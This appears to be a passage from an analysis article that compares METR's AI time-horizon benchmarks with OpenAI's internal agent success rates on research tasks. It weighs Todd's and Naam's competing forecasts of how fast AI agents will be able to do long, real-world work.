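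For comparison, Naam estimated a METR-style horizon for the same companies' newest models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. This method gave 33 times the real figure for OpenAI, or nearly nine hours, and 41 times the real figure for Google, or about six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

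By the same rule of thumb, Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. That is close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's new tasks, so the benchmarks are at least consistent with one another, though Naam objects that they all share the same fault.

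METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that favour AI, as Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, drawing on METR's own list of the differences. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or judgements of value. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with others, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Witkin concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since METR's tasks include real programming and machine-learning problems. But the differences are a good reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week.

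METR's newer tests support part of Naam's argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November report that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI had already warned that the acceleration it measured might not extend to work that is hard to check, because reinforcement learning depends on checking.

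An earlier METR experiment used a task with a clear score but no known solution. Six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. The models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The two best models, both older than GPT-6 Astra, were GPT-5.5, which gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5%.

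### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

On 18 November, OpenAI published its latest estimates of how often its agents succeed at research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Google has published similar figures for only one period, so they don't show a trend.

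OpenAI's results vary widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The 25% is surprising because AI gets some of its best benchmark results in writing code. One explanation is that this code has to work with a large existing system that a newcomer would not understand, while METR's tasks are self-contained. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that researchers often have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

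Human times are also defined differently for the two kinds of task. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the problem. Naam says someone who already knows the field and the code could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take an OpenAI engineer one hour. This could explain a factor of ten in Naam's comparison, leaving gaps of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, or roughly two doublings.

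OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Such changes can also lower the success rate. An agent that completes 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones succeeds 50% of the time if three-quarters of its tasks are easy. If researchers come to trust it and make half of its tasks hard, its success rate falls to 40%, although the agent has not changed.

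An agent with a low 80% horizon can still be useful. In an OpenAI poll that Infobae cites, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have worked with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. A researcher can run several agents at once, discard what fails and keep the rest. This works only when checking the result takes much less time than doing the task.

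### Where Todd and Naam disagree

Todd's main claim is about forecasts, and Naam's evidence does not contradict it. Most LEAP panellists predicted scores that were too low, whether or not the scores matter outside the test. Revenue was also higher than expected, which shows that customers found the systems useful. It does not show that agents can do a week's work unaided, because the systems could have been useful for thousands of short tasks instead.

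Naam cites Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. That is a reasonable reading of the benchmark trend, but OpenAI's figures contradict it for ordinary research work, where agents fail on most tasks of four to eight hours.

Todd and Naam also draw different conclusions about the future. If real work were a constant 33 times as demanding as METR's tasks, agents would reach any given task length about five doublings later. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would delay the changes Todd expects by 18 months but not prevent them. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

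OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, assuming that success falls as tasks get longer along the kind of curve METR uses, and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved relatively more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they extend a curve based on two points to tasks much shorter than either. Still, they agree with Naam's estimate and fit the Princeton finding that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy.

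METR's November report on Anthropic attributed a near doubling in the pace of progress mostly to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, agents that often fail on real tasks are already speeding up research a great deal. However, the index is built from benchmarks, so anyone who doubts that benchmark gains carry over to real work can also doubt this acceleration.
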